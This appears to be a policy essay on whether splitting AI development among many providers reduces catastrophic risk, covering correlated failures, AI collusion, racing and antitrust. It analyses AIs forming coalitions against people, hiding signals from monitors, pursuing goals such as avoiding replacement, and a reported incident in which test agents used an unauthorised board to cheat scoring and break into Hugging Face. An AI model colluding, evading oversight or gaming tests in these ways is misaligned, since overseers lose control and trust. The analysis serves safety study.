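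Retraining doesn't help if the data lack the relevant cases. Suppose one kind of emergency makes up one in 1,000 cases. A dataset of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no such emergency, and every model trained on that dataset would have the same gap. The developer would need about 4,600 cases to cut the chance to 1%.

Training models on separate data is a more dependable way to keep them from failing together. If a model has a 10% chance of failing on a particular case, three models trained on independent datasets of the same size have a 0.1% chance of all failing on it. A developer with a fixed amount of data could divide it, although each model would then learn from less. *Monoculture Robust Learning* shows that, in a simple setting, two models trained on separate halves of the data can fail together less often than a single model trained on all of it fails.

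The proofs cover programs that sort cases into two categories, not language models. Most language model developers train on much the same public text, so separate datasets would be hard to find. A regulator might have more success with specialised data. It could divide power companies' incident records between two developers, for instance, but each model would learn from only half of the rare emergencies.

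### Why counting providers is not enough

Four providers with equal market shares have a concentration index of 2,500. If their models were as correlated as the ones Ross and colleagues measured, averaging all four would be about as useful as averaging 1.6 independent models. That correlation comes from trading scenarios, so the figure for any critical job could be much higher or lower. It can't be worked out from the number of providers, because models from different companies may share a teacher model, training data or sources of information.

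A regulator would do better to record how often the models fail together on the specific task, which models supplied their training data, and what information they both rely on. A single number would not be enough, as with Meng and Chen's proposed cap on correlation in finance.

Measuring joint failures could also change which models an operator should buy. Suppose two leading models each fail on 1% of cases, with a correlation of 0.5, while two weaker models each fail on 3%, with a correlation of 0.1:

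| | Two leading models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Each fails on | 1% of cases | 3% of cases |
| Both fail on | 0.51% | 0.38% |
| Exactly one fails on | 1.0% | 5.2% |

The weaker pair fails together less often but produces about five times as many disagreements for engineers to resolve. The weaker pair is safer if they can resolve them in time, but the leading pair may be better if they usually run out of time and a default is used instead.

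Operators are unlikely to choose the weaker pair on their own because, as Ross and colleagues point out, each firm has an incentive to use the most capable model available.

### Shared errors and shared goals

All these studies measure whether models make the same mistakes, such as wrong answers, bad forecasts or failures to resist an attack. A takeover by misaligned AI would depend more on whether models pursue the same unintended goals, or different goals that lead them to act the same way. The studies provide little evidence about such goals.

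The number of errors two models share does not establish whether they share an unintended goal. Both of the grid operator's models might misread the same maintenance notice while trying to keep the power on, as intended. Two capable models that both had the goal of avoiding replacement could answer every benchmark question correctly, so the error statistics would not reveal that goal.

Shared goals could have some of the same causes as shared errors. If developers reward their models for the same things, and those rewards encourage a goal the developers didn't intend, several models might acquire it separately. Distillation could also pass a goal from one model to another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a model with a particular trait generated data that did not appear to mention the trait. A student model trained on that data still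 acquired the trait, which in one version was misalignment. This did not happen when the teacher and student came from different base models, which gives some support for requiring model diversity.

Correlated misalignment would weaken the protection in the earlier example of five systems, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the five are independent, the chance that at least three are misaligned is 0.86%. If there is a 25% chance that a common cause makes all five turn out the same way, and they are otherwise independent, the chance rises to (0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 0.86%), or about 3.1%. If the chance of a common cause is 50%, it rises to 5.4%. Fragmentation would still help, but much less than if the systems were independent.

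Nobody knows which of these figures is closest, and we can't infer it from the correlation of 0.48 between trading models. To find out, researchers would have to test models from several developers in situations where an unintended goal would change their behaviour, such as when an operator tries to replace them, without the models realising it's a test.

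## Whether different AIs would combine against people

Building AIs on different base models may do little to stop them from forming a coalition against people. Some writers on AI risk think such a coalition is almost certain to form once AI systems are far more capable than people. Their critics reply that people could make a coalition hard to form, or could offer some of the AIs a better deal.

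### The pessimist argument

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) imagines 20 superintelligences (AI systems much smarter than any person) that all want different things. He expects them to cooperate with one another and leave people out. A deal depends on each side knowing whether the other will keep its word, and a superintelligence might find this out by reasoning about the other's code. People can't reason reliably about such code, so they can't take part in the deal.

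In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs microscopic machines, and an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the designs. The checker gains nothing from a world full of staples, so it has no reason of its own to approve a dangerous design. But the designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its work. If the checker can verify the commitment, it does better by approving. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new AI inside the design. The new AI would divide everything between the designer and the checker, and only a superhuman checker would notice the code.

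The grid operator's control and protection models are in the same position. If both were misaligned and capable enough, the protection model might approve a harmful command in return for a share of what the control model gained.

Pessimists suggest several ways for AIs to reach a deal under supervision. The AIs might not need to communicate, because better reasoners should think more alike and so predict one another more easily. Similarly, two suspects who know each other well may give the police the same alibi without having agreed on it. AIs that can communicate could hide messages in ordinary text. They could also agree to build a new AI that pursued a mixture of their goals, and give it all their resources.

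This requires abilities well beyond people's. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and researchers can't yet read its goals from them. An AI that could would also have to verify that the other AI was actually running the code it had inspected. Evolution selected people for their ability to predict one another, but AI developers may have little reason to train their models for it. AIs of roughly human ability may therefore be no better than people at making such deals.

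### A weak party between two powers

A simpler version of the argument doesn't assume that AIs can read each other's code. Suppose a small tribe meets explorers from two industrial powers that hate each other. The tribe knows where the minerals are, so it offers to help one power cheat the other in return for protection. The offer is reasonable, but the two powers talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe. One power hints at the offer to gain an advantage in another negotiation. The other works out what the tribe proposed and makes a better offer, and the two powers divide the land.

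The two powers don't need to like or trust each other much to combine. They do so because they can bargain faster and in more detail than the tribe can, and because they have bigger matters to settle with each other. AIs that exchange thousands of messages while a person reads one would have the same bargaining advantage.

Some weak parties in history have fared better. In the late 19th century, Siam kept its independence between British Burma and French Indochina, partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer to a common border. In 1896 they negotiated an agreement, without Siam, to leave its central region alone. But Siam also gave up large territories to both. A weak party can survive when stronger ones bargain over it, but the terms depend on the stronger parties' interests.

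### Why different goals don't make AIs enemies

One objection is that AIs with different goals would be natural enemies. If each wants to remake the world in its own way, anything one controls is lost to the other, and an alliance will last only until one partner is strong enough to betray the other. Game theorists call this a constant-sum game: the players' total payoff is fixed, so one player can gain only what another loses.

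Two AIs that each want to control everything may still have reason to cooperate, because people could switch both off. Suppose an AI's payoff is 1 if it ends up controlling everything and 0 otherwise. The two payoffs add up to 1 if either AI wins but to 0 if people switch both off, so the game is not constant-sum. Both AIs would rather toss a coin for control, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.5, than be switched off.

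An AI would be indifferent between being switched off and a coin toss over whether it or its rival wins only if the rival's victory were as bad for it as its own would be good. If winning is worth 1 to it, losing to the rival −1 and being switched off 0, the coin toss is also worth 0. But an AI that wants to make staples has no particular objection to a rival making paperclips, so it would prefer the coin toss. In an online discussion, Yudkowsky accepted that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but he thought that building such a pair would take far more control over AIs' goals than current training methods allow.

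The objection is stronger when it considers people, because an AI could ally with them against another AI. Different goals alone don't make that less likely than an alliance between the two AIs. The pessimist argument therefore depends on a further claim, that AIs can make reliable deals with each other more easily than with people. An alliance between AIs might break up later, but that would do little to help people who had already lost control.

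### A small game

Suppose two AIs could try to seize everything people control, which we value at 1. They need each other to do it, would succeed with probability 0.6, and would split the gains equally. If they fail, they get nothing. Joining the attempt is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to each AI. An AI prefers to side with people only if people can credibly promise it more than 0.3.

The answer changes with the number of AIs (n), the chance that people expose the plot before it starts (e), and trust. Let t be the probability, in the AI's judgement, that people will keep their promise, and u the probability that the other AIs will share the prize as agreed. People must then promise more than

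0.6 × (1 − e) × u/(n × t)

In the basic game e is 0, n is 2, and the AI trusts everyone completely.

| Change from the basic game | Value of joining | People must promise more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ten AIs share the prize | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| People have a 50% chance of exposing the plot | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| The AI gives people a 50% chance of keeping their promise | 0.30 | 0.60 |
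| The AI gives people a 25% chance of keeping their promise | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| The AI gives both people and the other AI a 25% chance | 0.075 | 0.30 |

Trust matters most when the AI trusts one side more than the other. If it trusts the other AI completely but gives people only a 25% chance of keeping their promise, people would have to promise more than the whole prize, so no promise is enough. If it distrusts both equally, the distrust cancels out and people again need to promise only 0.3 of the prize.

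Having more AIs reduces each one's share, but this helps people only if the plot needs nearly all of them. If ten AIs must all take part, people can stop the plot by paying one of them a little more than 0.06. If the plot can go ahead without a few of them, people may have to pay most of the group. Paying all ten costs 0.6 in total, the same as paying both AIs in the basic game.

A plot with more members also has more chances of being exposed. If each AI independently has a 10% chance of giving the plot away, two AIs keep it secret 81% of the time and ten only 35%. But ten AIs may be more likely than two to succeed if nobody exposes them.

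Competition authorities already use rewards to break up cartels. The first company to report a price-fixing cartel to the US Justice Department can avoid criminal prosecution, which gives every member a reason to confess before the others do. Governments could offer a similar reward to the first AI that exposed a plot among AIs. They would need to check the evidence carefully, since an AI could invent a plot to collect the reward or to have a rival shut down.

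The game also assumes that twice as much of the prize is worth twice as much to an AI. If an AI values each extra bit less than the last, it may prefer a safe small share to a gamble on a large one. For example, an AI that values a share x at √x would accept anything above 0.18 in the basic game.

### Drexler's conditions

Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can prevent AIs from colluding by how they set them to work. He is mainly considering systems that answer questions. Several different models would propose plans, others would look for faults, and people would choose among the plans. He accepts that each model might be untrustworthy and asks what would make deception a losing strategy.

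Drexler repeated his list of conditions in a 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. The first two columns below paraphrase the list, and the third applies each condition to an automated economy.

| Helps AIs combine | Makes combining fragile | In an automated economy |
|---|---|---|
| There are few of them | There are many | Many agents may run on a few base models |
| The plan works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins the plan | It depends on whether another AI can block the action |
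| They have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict | Models often share training data or a teacher model |
| Any two can communicate freely | Messages pass only through limited channels | Agents negotiate and trade all day |
| They make repeated decisions that others can see | Each makes a single decision with little visibility | Orders and prices recur, and many are public |
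| They all know these circumstances | They lack shared knowledge of what matters | Many agents can read the same news |

Most of the conditions that make collusion fragile are useful for other reasons. For instance, an organisation gets better answers by comparing several proposals, and more consistent results from a model that doesn't change between tasks. If such a model also keeps no memory of earlier tasks, it can't build a relationship with another AI or easily tell whether a question is a test.

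But an automated economy meets few of these conditions unless people deliberately design it to. Companies want their agents to remember customers, exchange information and bargain with other companies' agents. Drexler's argument therefore supports a carefully arranged group of advisers, or the grid operator's pair of models, better than it supports a market full of AI agents.

Readers of Drexler's work raised similar doubts about whether this would work in practice. Copies of one model might cooperate without communicating because each can predict that the others will choose as it does. Developers would find it hard to limit messages between models that work over the internet, and most language models learn from much the same text. Drexler answered that he only needed to show that some arrangements could prevent collusion, and that people could choose those. He would treat several copies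 as a single source of information. He also suggested denying copies a shared clock, so they couldn't coordinate their timing, and rerunning them from saved states to see whether their answers changed.

The risk of collusion depends on both the number of models and the quality of the design. One reader who was convinced by Drexler's argument about large, well-designed groups still expected two superintelligences to collude in an unrestricted contest. Safe designs also cost money, and most software developers may not pay for them unless they already worry about collusion.

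### AIs that side with people

If some AIs are at least partly aligned, people have natural allies. Suppose two AIs both want to keep people alive, but one wants to abolish pleasure and the other wants to maximize it. Neither AI has the goals its developers intended, but the obvious compromise is to keep people alive and leave their pleasures alone. Because their errors differ, the two AIs together could treat people better than either would alone.

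Such a coalition might also hold together more easily than AIs that share only a wish to be free of people. It could then work with human institutions to contain a misaligned minority. A supporter of this view cited the Second World War, in which the democracies cooperated more closely than the Axis powers did. Another participant objected that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did much of the fighting in Europe. The war is poor evidence either way, because shared values and a shared enemy both held the Allies together.

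This argument holds only if the partly aligned AIs are strong enough to matter and don't all have the same fault. Even if such a coalition succeeded, people might survive but no longer be in charge, because they would depend on its members' continued good will.

An AI might also spare people out of self-interest. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) presents a simple economic model in which a superintelligence that wants wealth stops short of taking everything, under "surprisingly weak conditions". The model draws on familiar ideas about rulers and bandits. A ruler who takes a share of everything a country produces loses income by ruining the country, and a ruler whose subjects can leave has to treat them better. If producers buy on credit and repay with what they make, a bandit has little to steal today and may gain more by trading.

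These incentives last only while people can produce something that the AI wants and can't get more easily without them. They also protect people's lives and part of their income, but not their control, since an AI could rule people while taxing them carefully.

### Legal rights that make promises credible

Trust is people's weak point in the game. In a separate law article, Goldstein and Salib, who wrote the essay on natural monopoly, propose to remedy this by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue for these rights to keep humans safe, not for the welfare of AIs.

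They begin with a conflict between people and misaligned AIs in which each side fears the other. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1. A surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, since it gives 4 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful and 1 instead of 0 if it attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1, although peace would have given both 3.

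Enforceable contracts would let the two sides build up many small trades, each worth more than breaking the agreement. Over time, the value of future trade could exceed the gains from war. Goldstein and Salib think a right not to suffer harm would achieve much less, because it would give neither side a reason to keep dealing with the other.

In the small game, such rights work by raising t. If courts reliably enforced people's promises and an AI's estimate of t rose from 25% to 75%, people would have to promise only 0.4 instead of an impossible 1.2. The AI might still doubt that later governments would keep the law. Paying part of the reward in advance would help, but the AI could use the money to prepare a takeover.

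Critics of the proposal worry that AIs would end up owning almost everything. Goldstein and Salib reply by citing comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at every task. An AI that wanted to find prime numbers might be better than people at maintaining servers, but it would rather use its chips to search for primes and pay people to maintain the servers. The critics answer that developers can build more chips and copy AI workers on demand, so the AI may not have to choose between the two jobs for long. Goldstein and Salib accept that trade could eventually stop benefiting people, but they expect the benefits to last longer than most writers on AI risk assume.

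### Stronger systems built later

In his exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky accepted that developers might build relatively weak AIs that did not cooperate with each other. But he asked how people could use those AIs to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Preventing today's models from cooperating is not much use if the next ones can coordinate.

Drexler answered that weaker systems could be excellent at limited tasks, such as engineering design, planning and looking for weaknesses in defences. People could use these systems to improve their defences before stronger systems arrived. Defenders would move first and could commit far more physical resources, so a later AI could plan an attack but would have little chance of carrying it out.

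Less careful developers might build the stronger system first, though, and some dangers may be much easier to create than to defend against. Fragmentation doesn't remove either problem. At best it gives people time, which helps only if they use it to improve their defences.

A long period of good behaviour would also be weak evidence that the danger had passed. AIs could obey human law for years because breaking it wasn't in their interest, and then agree on new rules once their combined power exceeded people's. A regulator would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever models became much more capable or took over more work.

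### What price-setting experiments show

Economists have tested whether language models cooperate without being told to, though only over prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit for competing sellers in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices and leave notes for themselves, but they couldn't message each other. Prices rose well above the competitive level.

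Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. The agents charged less when reminded that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume, though their prices were still above the competitive level. Their written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

Later experiments gave agents more ways to cooperate. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin, Ojha and colleagues found that agents selling several products could divide the market by specialising in different ones. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues found that sellers were more likely to collude when they could talk to one another, and that some models colluded more readily than others.

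High prices can last without an agreement. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a month at high prices and 6 at competitive ones. A seller that undercuts the other earns 14 for one month, and then both charge competitive prices. Over a year, keeping prices high earns 120, while undercutting in the first month earns 14 + (11 × 6) = 80. If the market lasts only one month, undercutting earns 14 instead of 10.

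These experiments resemble the conditions in which Drexler expects collusion to be easy. There are few sellers, they make the same decision many times, and they can see what the others did. In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, both sellers also ran on the same model. The agents were also following their instructions, since high prices raised profits. The results are good evidence that language models can cooperate without an explicit agreement, but they don't show that models would act together against the people who run them.

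AIs would also find it hard to practise a takeover. Sellers can test each other with small price changes and retaliate the next month, but AIs that tried to seize power and failed might not get a second attempt. They would need some other reason to trust one another, such as the verified commitments that Yudkowsky describes. If the takeover succeeded, they would have more reason to keep their promises to one another than to people, because they would still have to deal with each other but would no longer need to deal with people.

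### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI that were taking a cybersecurity test worked together for several days to break into Hugging Face. They coordinated on a message board they did not have permission to use, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board. Within four hours, they found a general way to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

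Running agents in separate environments evidently didn't stop them from communicating. This is a serious warning for any policy that relies on keeping AIs apart, including the rule that the grid's protection model may not see the control model's reasoning. Some agents behaved differently, and at least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but refusing alone doesn't stop the others.

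The incident is weak evidence about whether models from rival developers would combine against people. The agents all came from OpenAI, faced the same kind of test and were trying to pass it, so they had far more in common than models from different companies might have. They were also trying to cheat on a test, which is very different from planning to take power from people.

The investigation also had limits. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact their report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Some readers still objected to the terms of the investigators' access.

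Researchers could test whether models from different developers are less likely to collude than models from the same one. They could have one model check another and see whether the checker covers up a harmful action in return for a benefit. If mixed pairs colluded much less often, this would support a diversity mandate, at least for models about as capable as those tested.

### What a mandate could change

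A diversity mandate could make the AIs in one critical job less alike, but it would do more to prevent coalitions if it also controlled how they communicate. The grid operator already hides the control model's reasoning from the protection model. It could also require commands in a fixed format and round them to the nearest 10 megawatts, which would leave the control model little room to hide a signal in the numbers. For each decision, it could start a fresh copy of the protection model with no memory of earlier decisions.

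The operator could also test the protection model with fake commands. If half of the dangerous commands it receives are fakes that it can't distinguish from real ones, approving one carries a 50% chance of exposure, which halves the value of joining a plot in the small game. The fakes would have to be realistic, and engineers would have to keep them from reaching the grid.

Concentration limits could increase the number of providers whose AIs would have to combine against people. With a 30% cap, models from two providers could still do more than half of critical work. With a 20% cap, it would take three providers, and with a 10% cap, six. The coalition would need that many members only if the providers used different base models. A plot that depended on a single vital sector also might not need half of the economy.

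Competition law might help in a small way. Companies can get into trouble for exchanging sensitive information with competitors, so they already have a reason to record and limit what their agents tell other companies' agents. But some measures that help competition would also make it easier for AIs to coordinate. Common formats that let a customer change AI provider quickly may also let different providers' agents work together more smoothly. A regulator could require both easy switching and records that people can inspect, though people might miss hidden messages.

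These rules can't keep AI agents from communicating across a whole economy, because most of their work is ordering, selling and negotiating. The rules also can't make people's promises more believable or give the models better goals. They are likely to work best in a few critical jobs, with models that still can't read one another much better than people can.

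## Whether more competitors make AI development less careful

Fragmentation requires several developers, who may race one another. A company that fears losing to a rival may shorten its tests or release a model before it understands the model's faults. Each developer would then be more likely to build a misaligned system, which could cancel the benefit of having several developers. Developers could agree to slow down, but an agreement between competitors might violate antitrust law.

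### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the racing objection mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can overtake a much more capable one by taking more risks.

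Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, and so expects to lose less from its own carelessness.

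Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability and when they know everyone's. The table shows results from their formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

| Chance of disaster when teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 6 | Five teams, µ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
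| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is in the second row, where five teams are safer than two when µ is 6. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if that capability is low, and with five teams the winner is less likely to have low capability. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8.

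The case where adding teams reduces the danger probably doesn't describe the AI industry well. Developers publish test scores and sell their models to one another's staff, so they know a good deal about their rivals' capabilities, except for unreleased models. When teams know everyone's capability, more teams always increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number, and that splitting teams would help only in very specific situations.

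The model assumes one race with one winner and no chance to correct a mistake afterwards. It also leaves out fast followers, which may weaken the incentive to race, because a company that can catch up within months loses less by coming second, much as if e were lower. The paper gives no estimate of µ or e for real developers, so we can't use it to judge how large the danger is.

The earlier example of five independent systems can show how much carelessness would cancel the benefit of fragmentation. Suppose racing raised each system's chance of being misaligned from 10% to 25%. The chance of a misaligned majority would rise from 0.86% to 10.4%, slightly worse than the 10% risk with one careful developer. The chance of at least one misaligned system would be 76%. Each developer's risk could therefore more than double before fragmentation stopped helping against harms that need a majority of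 systems, but harms that need only one would become much more likely.

### What a single developer would lack

A lone team in the model is perfectly safe because it would cut corners only to beat a rival. A real developer with no rivals could still make honest mistakes, and no outsider would have a comparable AI model or the skills to find them.

Suppose a developer's own tests find 70% of serious faults. If a rival tests the same model and independently finds 70% of them too, only 9% go undetected, instead of 30%. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. A monopolist could hire outside testers, but it would choose them and decide what they saw unless the law required otherwise.

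Competitors also give employees who object to a developer's safety practices another place to work. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic as a company more focused on safety. Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". His complaint supports the objection that competition makes developers less careful, but a researcher who resigned from the only developer for the same reason would have to leave the field.

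Companies may even compete to be careful, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also has to race towards more powerful AI to have this influence, which makes others race as well.

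Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports an argument by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that customers won't buy a dangerous product, so developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour. That incentive may work for faults customers notice, but it works less well for a hidden goal that affects the model's behaviour only once the model has enough power to act on it.

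A single developer would be dangerous even if its model did exactly what it was told. The developer's leaders would direct the system that did most of the economy's work, and a government that depended on that system could hardly discipline them. A merger that slowed the race would reduce the danger from careless development but give those leaders this power, and the merger might be impossible to reverse.

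### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

Developers could stay separate and still agree to be careful. In the United States, the main legal obstacle is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

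In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) examines what this means for AI developers. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, wants to reduce catastrophic risk without abandoning competition policy. The table follows his analysis.

| What the developers do | How a US court would probably judge it |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself to pause | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
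| They sign a contract to delay or pause models when one fails a safety test | At considerable risk of being illegal per se, as a restriction of output |
| Each signs up with the same auditor, whose findings make all of them pause | Uncertain, with some chance of a hearing under the rule of reason |
| They pause because a law requires it | Lawful |
| They share test results, attack methods or reports of incidents | Probably lawful under the rule of reason, if they leave out prices and release plans |
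| They pool computing power or staff for safety research | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
| They set a minimum price for their safest models, or divide up customers | Illegal per se |

The first four rows come from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test new models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. Everyone would resume only after meeting preset safety thresholds.

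Sharing test results is less risky, but results for an unreleased model may reveal when its developer plans to launch it and how good it will be. If competitors used this information to avoid launching at the same time, a court might see the safety programme as a way to reduce competition.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause needs firm commitments, a duty to notify, checks on compliance, and consequences for cheating to work, but that these features would also prove in court that an agreement existed. Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit, as the Supreme Court did with the engineers who refused to discuss fees.

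Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output, and that the law protects them as a necessary part of a legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the AI companies have hurt their own case by talking about slowing down. They could have proposed joint safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect. That might help in court, but a judge could still ask whether the delay was the real purpose.

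Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would survive an antitrust challenge, but he worries that companies won't risk it. In August 2026 Just Security reported that employees of some leading developers often said off the record that their companies' lawyers' worries about antitrust were a central reason for not cooperating more. Such accounts are hard to check, and a company that doesn't want to help its rivals may use the law as an excuse.

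The law also stops companies from agreeing to be less careful. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for working together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreeing not to do better than the law required. AI developers could do the same with safety, for example by agreeing that none would test for longer than a month. A broad exemption for "safety cooperation" might make such a deal harder to punish.

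### Felstead's remedies

Felstead (2026), *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, and Felstead's longer paper propose changes to existing laws and guidance. The first is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. That act already guarantees the rule of reason for joint research under a contract. Companies that notify the authorities can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it probably doesn't cover a pause. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time, and are open to review.

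His second model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from the most advanced AI models. It would cover exchanging "information or assistance" to prevent or reduce such a risk, so it would protect a warning about a dangerous model more clearly than an agreement to stop building one. The authorities could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct under the draft.

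The Justice Department and the FTC could also issue guidance without Congress. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors described "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally leave alone. One covered partners with no more than 20% of a market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could take its place. Felstead notes that neither would help the leading AI developers much. But the second test is close to what fragmentation requires, because it depends on how many independent efforts would remain.

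The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. They had not issued one by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Developers can ask the Justice Department for a "business review", a letter stating whether the department currently intends to sue over a particular plan. It may decline to answer, and can change its mind later.

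Neither guidance nor a letter binds private plaintiffs. The subscribers who sued four AI companies in September over an alleged slowdown agreement could have sued even if the department had approved such an agreement. Only Congress can remove most of the legal risk of a joint pause.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In a June 2026 essay, the Anthropic Institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead. Felstead wrote his article on pauses in response.

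The Hugging Face incident in July made the question urgent. OpenAI then paused some of its training, slowed its other development and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026).

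Each company said it decided to pause on its own, so these pauses raise few problems under section 1. They are also some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the racing model, because developers with close rivals did give up time for safety. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another company.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to slow down enough for safety research to catch up. He proposed that developers first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, such as those on computing power or using AI to improve AI. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian countries.

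Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call for pacing and promised similar access for evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, so it cannot compel a pause or change the Sherman Act.

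### Whether anyone received antitrust protection

AI companies have asked for relief from antitrust law. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

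Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, since both could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Antitrust Division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two officials from the previous administration, also saw no need for an exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

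OpenAI partly agreed with the officials. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver. This suggests the law is not stopping companies from discussing safety. The talks apparently did not cover an agreement to slow down, so they are weak evidence about whether the law would stop companies from agreeing to a pause.

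Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the exemption had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still seeking additions to that bill in November.

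As of early December 2026, no AI developer is known to have received an antitrust exemption. In November, lawyers were still publishing advice such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). If the Banks–Schiff proposal becomes law, it would protect warnings between developers, but an agreement on the pace of development would still need separate permission.

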